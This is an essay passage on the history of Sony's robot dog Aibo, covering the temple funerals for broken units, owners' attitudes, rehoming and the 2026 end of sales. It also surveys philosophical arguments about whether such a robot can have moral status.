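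This reading captures the mood of the occasion better than talk of belief in souls does. But it relies heavily on one unusually playful priest, along with conversations with another priest, a technology consultant and Norimatsu. The owner who wrote about crying may have found nothing funny in the occasion. The three readings are compatible and may fit different people. The priest enjoyed the paradox, the technicians wanted to show respect, and at least some owners wanted help in letting go.

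### What owners believed

The little evidence about the people who gave up their robots consists mainly of a few sentences from letters, chosen by the company or by reporters. The statement near the top of Suzuki's 2015 article that owners feel their AIBOs have souls comes from Norimatsu, who was speaking about his customers. Other outlets guessed at the owners' feelings. WAMC's *In Japan, Old Robot Dogs Get A Buddhist Send-Off*, an American public radio story based on press reports, compares the service with the last day of a living dog's life and supposes that it "must have been" as hard for the owners of the 114 robots, most of whom did not attend.

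Many people also assume that the Japanese are especially ready to see robots as alive. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, attributes owners' openness partly to Japanese attitudes to robots and partly to human psychology in general. Robertson goes further, arguing that Japanese religious traditions don't pressure people to separate the living from the lifeless, and that in Shinto, the native religion, manufactured things, including robots, have vital forces.

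The anthropologist Fabio Gygi disputes this in *Robot Companions*. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and the popular picture of it as an ancient nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. Gygi calls the idea of a Japanese "techno-animism" a belief about what other people believe. He gives the example of Japanese factories, many of which held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but dropped the custom as robots became common. If workers had thought that every robot contained a spirit, they should have kept consecrating new ones.

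Gygi also draws on the anthropologist Akinori Kubo's fieldwork at gatherings of AIBO owners. At one of these, an AIBO stopped in front of a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. Its developers would have blamed a sensor for missing the obstacle, but its owner attributed it to a mischievous and reckless personality. Even so, Kubo found that owners did not consider AIBO to be alive, but found it an "enigmatic existence". Kubo's fieldwork is better evidence about owners than anything in the funeral reports, because he observed them directly. But people who go to meetings with a working AIBO may view the robots differently from people who have just given up a broken one.

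Shih writes that owners mourned AIBO even though they fully understood what it was. The letters and Kubo's findings are consistent with this, so a funeral isn't good evidence that the people who wanted it believed the robot had been alive. This evidence can't show how many owners grieved or for how long.

### The ending of the 2018 model

The funerals may have helped to bring Aibo back. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the funerals contributed to Sony's decision to relaunch it, and a former Sony executive speaking at one of the services cited AIBO's popularity after 2006 as one reason, according to Anthropology News. Both men had some reason at the time to be generous about the funerals' influence. The relaunch did not directly help owners of the old robots, because Sony did not resume repairs on them, but it prompted many owners to look for a repairer or to donate a robot that was beyond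 repair.

In 2023 Sony started a "foster parent" programme in Japan for the ERS-1000. Owners who cancel their service plan can give the robot to the company, which repairs it and passes it on to a hospital or other institution. According to TweakTown's *Sony Japan has created a foster care program to find new homes*, Sony may instead use the robot to maintain other aibo, depending on its condition. Sony now runs the kind of donor system that A-Fun had to improvise. One aibo wanders around the ear, nose and throat department of a university hospital in Kawasaki, where a doctor says it eases long waits and makes reluctant children more willing to be examined. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who runs the programme at Sony, compares the donors' feelings to those of parents sending off their own child.

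On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling aibo in Japan once stocks ran out. It would still supply parts and repairs and sell the robot in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). On 27 November the Associated Press reported that Aibo robots were all sold out and no longer in production, in a story that ABC News published as *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). If that includes American stock, US sales had also ended by then.

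Sony has handled this ending better than the first in one respect, since owners already have an official place to send a robot they can't keep. But an ERS-1000 depends on Sony's servers to grow and to store its backups. A-Fun could keep an older AIBO working with salvaged parts and without Sony's help. An independent technician might replace a worn joint in an ERS-1000, but could not replace the servers. White and Katsuno report that Izumi Kawanishi, the head of Sony's robotics business, suggested in 2018 that the robot's "essence" is on those servers.

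When an aibo's body fails, a backup of what it learned may survive, whereas the owner of a broken AIBO could lose both at once. But closing the servers would affect every aibo on the same day, including those in perfect repair. AIBOs broke down one at a time, and parts from one could help repair another, but donor robots could not make up for a closed server. Shih expects users of other AI systems to feel a similar loss when a service they rely on goes offline.

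Rehoming involves a smaller version of the same loss. If Sony resets donated robots, as it tells owners to do before a handover, a robot sent to a hospital loses its stored memories of the family that owned it. Families who keep their robots need Sony's servers to stay on. As Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) reported it, the June announcement covered parts and repairs but did not say how long Sony would run the servers.

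## Whether a robot dog can have moral status

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong it. Most people think a dog has moral status and a garden chair does not. A guest who breaks the chair may wrong its owner, but not the chair itself. John Danaher (2020), in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, describes moral status as a set of ethical limits on how we treat something, regardless of our preferences. If the status is "significant", we may not harm the being without an overriding moral reason.

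Legal status is separate from moral status. According to *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, ships once had formal legal status because it was needed, but few people would say that a ship can be treated cruelly.

Suppose someone smashes a working aibo. One could object that this wrongs the aibo, that it wrongs the owner, who paid for the robot and was attached to it, or that it may be bad for the person who did it, who might become more callous. People often fail to distinguish these objections, but only the first requires the aibo to have moral status. The objection about the owner is easy to accept, since smashing someone's family photographs would wrong them in much the same way.

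The case can also vary. The Aibo may have an owner who loves it, or it may belong to nobody. The owner may also have a backup, so that a new body with the old memories arrives a week later.

### The argument from sentience

The most familiar argument against moral status for Aibo is short:

1. A thing has moral status only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad.
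2. Aibo is not sentient.
3. So Aibo has no moral status.

The first premise is based on the idea that people can wrong something only if its life can go badly from its own point of view. A dog with a broken leg suffers, but if an Aibo feels nothing, its broken leg is bad only for the people who wanted it to walk. The second premise is based on engineers' knowledge that the machine's "fear" and "joy" are stored numbers, which could also be kept in a spreadsheet.

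In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) question both premises. They ask how we can tell which property gives a being moral status, and how we can tell which beings have it when nobody can directly observe another creature's experiences. They also point out that a sentience criterion would exclude mountains, rivers and forests, which environmental ethicists often want to include.

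There is real doubt about other minds, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. Jilles Smids (2020) explains in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that dogs share an evolutionary history with us and have brains similar enough to ours for us to infer that they feel pain. An Aibo has no nerves and no such history. Someone who suspects that Aibo feels the "fear" it stores as a variable would need a reason that doesn't apply equally to every other program that stores a number and acts on it.

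The first premise, that moral status requires sentience, is easier to dispute. A person could think that a forest matters for its own sake although it feels nothing. The usual reasons for thinking so, such as the forest's place in an ecosystem, don't apply to a factory-made robot, so an opponent of the sentience argument needs a different reason for thinking that Aibo has moral status.

### Danaher's test of behaviour

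Danaher doesn't deny that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status. His disagreement is about how we find out who has it. He calls his view ethical behaviourism, and argues for it in this way:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
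3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher defends the first premise by arguing that we can learn about anyone's inner life only through their behaviour. He imagines someone discovering that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based biology. If the spouse is as loving as ever, it would be cruel to decide that they no longer have moral status. The behaviour must be consistent, however. If a friend limps into your office and sprints down the street the next day, they were probably faking, but you learn this from their behaviour too.

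Danaher's article does not mention Aibo. He uses chickens and mice to illustrate a low threshold for moral status. He thinks robots may already be near that threshold, but he adds that even the most sophisticated ones may fall short and that only detailed inquiry can settle the question.

Like a dog, an aibo seeks people out, changes its habits after praise or scolding, and comes to act uneasily around some people. But the comparison has to concern the behaviour that our duties to dogs are based on, and much of that is pain behaviour. When someone hits a dog, it yelps, recoils, and avoids that person afterwards. Sony's software treats both a slap and a harsh word as a scolding, whereas a dog reacts to them quite differently.

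An aibo is not roughly equivalent to a dog in the respect that matters most for moral status, and it probably falls short of a mouse too. A mouse can't offer a paw or find a charging station as an aibo can, but it flees from danger and reacts to injury, and those are the reasons people have for sparing it.

Smids makes an objection that would apply even if Sony built a much better robot. He imagines a robot that behaves like a real dog, wagging its tail when it sees its owner and screaming and running away when someone kicks it. The robot may scream because it feels pain, or because its designers built it to imitate a dog in pain. Smids thinks the second explanation is far more plausible, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain and doing so would not improve its outward performance.

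Smids asks what kind of reasoning Danaher's argument needs. Smids argues that a simple analogy between robots and animals only moderately supports a conclusion that Danaher states without qualification. The analogy also fails for a robot that searches for food like a hamster, roars like a lion and spins like a cat, since no animal behaves in all these ways. When a dog yelps, we infer that it feels pain, because pain best explains the yelp, and then conclude from the pain that the dog matters morally. If we also look for the best explanation of a robot's behavior, we have no good reason to exclude what we know about how it came to behave that way.

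Smids argues that this robot dog's design explains its behaviour better than pain would. Danaher had considered a version of this objection and replied that design can't cancel moral status, since people have bred animals for centuries and may one day engineer their children's genes. But Smids does not claim that designed things never have moral status.

Smids's robot dog is imaginary, and he mentions Aibo only once, together with the robot seal Paro, as robots whose users know, when asked, that the machines lack the emotions people project onto them. Still, his objection fits Aibo unusually well. Sony's engineers openly aimed at an "as if" impression of emotion, which is very strong evidence that they designed Aibo's displays of feeling as displays. The objection would be weaker against a robot whose cries nobody had planned, such as one that developed them through learning.

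Danaher's theory also has a problem with his definition of behaviour, which includes brain activity because scanners can record it. An engineer can read an aibo's emotion values far more easily than a neuroscientist can read a dog's brain, so these values should count too, and they make the robot look less like a dog. According to *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Danaher later revised the theory in response to critics. He broadened the evidence that counts and the acceptable ways of interpreting it, but still treated behaviour as sufficient.

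Danaher favours giving a being moral concern when we are unsure whether it deserves it, because he thinks wrongly excluding a being is worse than wrongly including one. Smids replies that wrongly including robots can also do harm. People may give them time and care that they could have given to other people, and someone might even risk their life to save a robot. Danaher's precaution gives little reason to include Aibo, because there is little doubt that it lacks moral status.

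### The relational view

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that the sentience argument starts in the wrong place. Applied to Aibo, their alternative looks something like this:

1. We never know what another being is in itself, only how it appears to us when we deal with it.
2. In practice, people first treat some beings as mattering and afterwards find the properties that are supposed to justify it.
3. So moral status depends on relationships and not on inner properties.
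4. Some people have the right kind of relationship with their Aibo.
5. So those Aibos have some moral status.

Their 2025 chapter supports the first three steps but does not discuss Aibo. The last two steps apply their view to Aibo. According to Danaher, they emphasised in an earlier article about animals that giving an animal a name and letting it live in our homes help bring it into our moral circle. Aibo has a name and lives indoors, and it also learns the faces of the family.

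Coeckelbergh also argues that language helps to create moral status, because people declare that something has it and keep acting accordingly. The temple funerals, where a priest spoke of the robots' souls, would be a good example. But the head of the repair company described the rite as turning the robot back into a machine, so people could presumably use words to take away moral status as well as to give it.

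In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) read Gunkel as giving robots moral status directly, through a person's response to meeting one, and Coeckelbergh as giving it indirectly, through the value robots have for people. If the status is indirect, it is hard to say how wronging an Aibo differs from wronging its owner.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker also explores a relational answer in *Can we wrong a robot?*, drawing on Eastern philosophy and deep ecology. Jecker thinks we can, according to the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, which gives the example of someone who kicks a robotic pet (not specifically an Aibo) down the stairs.

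An obvious objection to the relational view is that it makes moral status depend on being loved. An Aibo would have moral status while its family was devoted to it and lose it when they got bored. Worse, a stray dog that nobody cares about would seem to have less status than a cherished robot, although only the dog can suffer. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, questions whether the view escapes human chauvinism, since it makes a robot's standing depend on how humans relate to it. Sætra also argues that the view still relies indirectly on properties, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. People grow fond of an Aibo partly because it wags its tail and recognises them.

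Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that properties do matter, but as they appear to us within a relationship. They also deny that people can assign moral status however they like, because once a community has established a being's status, it is a social fact that no individual can change at will. This protects the dog from one person's indifference, but not from a whole community's. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh rightly condemn societies that treated some people as less than human. But they seem to need a standard that doesn't depend on the relationships people happened to have in order to say that those societies were mistaken and not just different.

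The fourth step also has a problem. Owners in the AIBO forums talked about their rapport with the robot but seldom gave it moral standing, which matters if relationships are what confer status.

### Protecting robots for people's sake

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, avoids the question of what a robot is owed. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, suggests that there may be reasons to protect robots for the sake of people:

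1. People respond to lifelike robots much as they respond to animals, even when they know how the robots work.
2. Someone who treats lifelike things cruelly may become crueller to living ones.
3. Society has an interest in preventing that.
4. So there is a reason to protect such robots from abuse, even if they feel nothing.

The second premise comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant was concerned for the people whom such a person might mistreat. Darling extends the argument to robotic companions, using the example of a toddler who kicks a robot pet. The parents step in partly because the toy was expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat.

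Unlike Danaher, Darling discusses AIBO itself. She uses it mainly to support the first premise. Some owners reported feeling guilty when they put their AIBO back in its box, and others took it out of the room while they changed so that it wouldn't "watch" them. (It did have a camera, so this was not entirely unreasonable.)

Darling adds that people don't protect animals consistently. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and few people cared about whales until recordings of their songs came out. If sentiment already shapes the law on animals, it could come to shape the law on robots. This may be a good prediction, but it does not by itself justify laws protecting robots.

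The second premise is the weak point because it is a causal claim and needs evidence. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports a talk in which Darling noted that some American states investigate a household for child abuse after a report of animal abuse, out of concern that the two go together. But a violent person might hurt both animals and children without one kind of abuse causing the other. Animals also suffer when abused, so a finding about animal abuse may not apply to robots. Darling ended the talk by calling for more experiments on how people bond with robots.

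Some people worry that abusing robots could lead to cruelty elsewhere. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) examined reactions to the abuse of several robots, though Aibo was not one of them. When the robot was a six-legged, spider-like machine, participants argued mostly about property and sentience. When it was a two-legged humanoid, they discussed the abuser's character, and one thought that such cruelty could "spill over elsewhere". Many treated an animal-like robot from the manufacturer Unitree as a stand-in for a living creature. These opinions are not evidence that abusing robots actually makes people crueler.

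A defender of Darling could make the weaker claim that smashing a robot dog for the pleasure of watching it struggle may reveal something ugly in a person, even if it doesn't make them any worse. This claim needs less evidence and seems right, but it depends on the motive. The technicians who took donated AIBOs apart destroyed far more robots than any vandal, and nobody would call them cruel.

Darling acknowledges that a law protecting robots would need to define mistreatment, would limit what owners may do with their property, and might discourage investment in robots. A careless definition could forbid dismantling AIBOs for the parts that kept others working. Parents can reasonably stop a child from kicking an aibo on a hunch that it is bad for the child's character, but legislators should want better evidence before they punish an adult for breaking their own aibo.

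### Three smashed robots

On any of these views, smashing an aibo wrongs an owner who loves it, but the views differ on whether the robot is also wronged. On the relational view it can be, because the family has made the robot part of its life. Danaher doubts that having no name or no relations with humans should make a critical difference to a robot that behaves like a being with moral status, and he thinks ownership is irrelevant, as it is for animals. On his view, smashing an aibo that passed his test would wrong the robot whether or not it had a family.

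If nobody owns the aibo, attacking it wrongs no one according to the sentience argument. The relational view also gives little reason to object, unless the encounter between the robot and its attacker counts as a relationship, in which case the robot's status would depend on how the attacker responds to it. Darling's argument still applies without an owner because it concerns possible harm to the attacker. It could support a law covering ownerless robots, which property rights do not protect.

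The restored aibo is the most difficult of the three cases. The owner gets back a robot that recognises them, and may feel they have lost little besides the money and a week of its company. Another owner might see the new body as a replacement and grieve for the old one. The relational view offers no obvious reason to call either owner mistaken. The attack reflects just as badly on the attacker's character despite the backup, unless the attacker knew about the backup and thought they were breaking a replaceable part.

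Danaher considers the objection that robots need less moral protection because people can replace their parts and restore their memories. He replies that cochlear implants don't make it acceptable to deafen someone. He allows that a robot may not need exactly the same protections as the being it resembles, and suggests that erasing its memories, as well as damaging its body, could be wrong. For a robot that passed his test, the factory reset that Sony recommends before a handover might therefore be worse than a hammer blow followed by a full restoration. An aibo does not pass, so an owner who resets one needs to consider only people's feelings.
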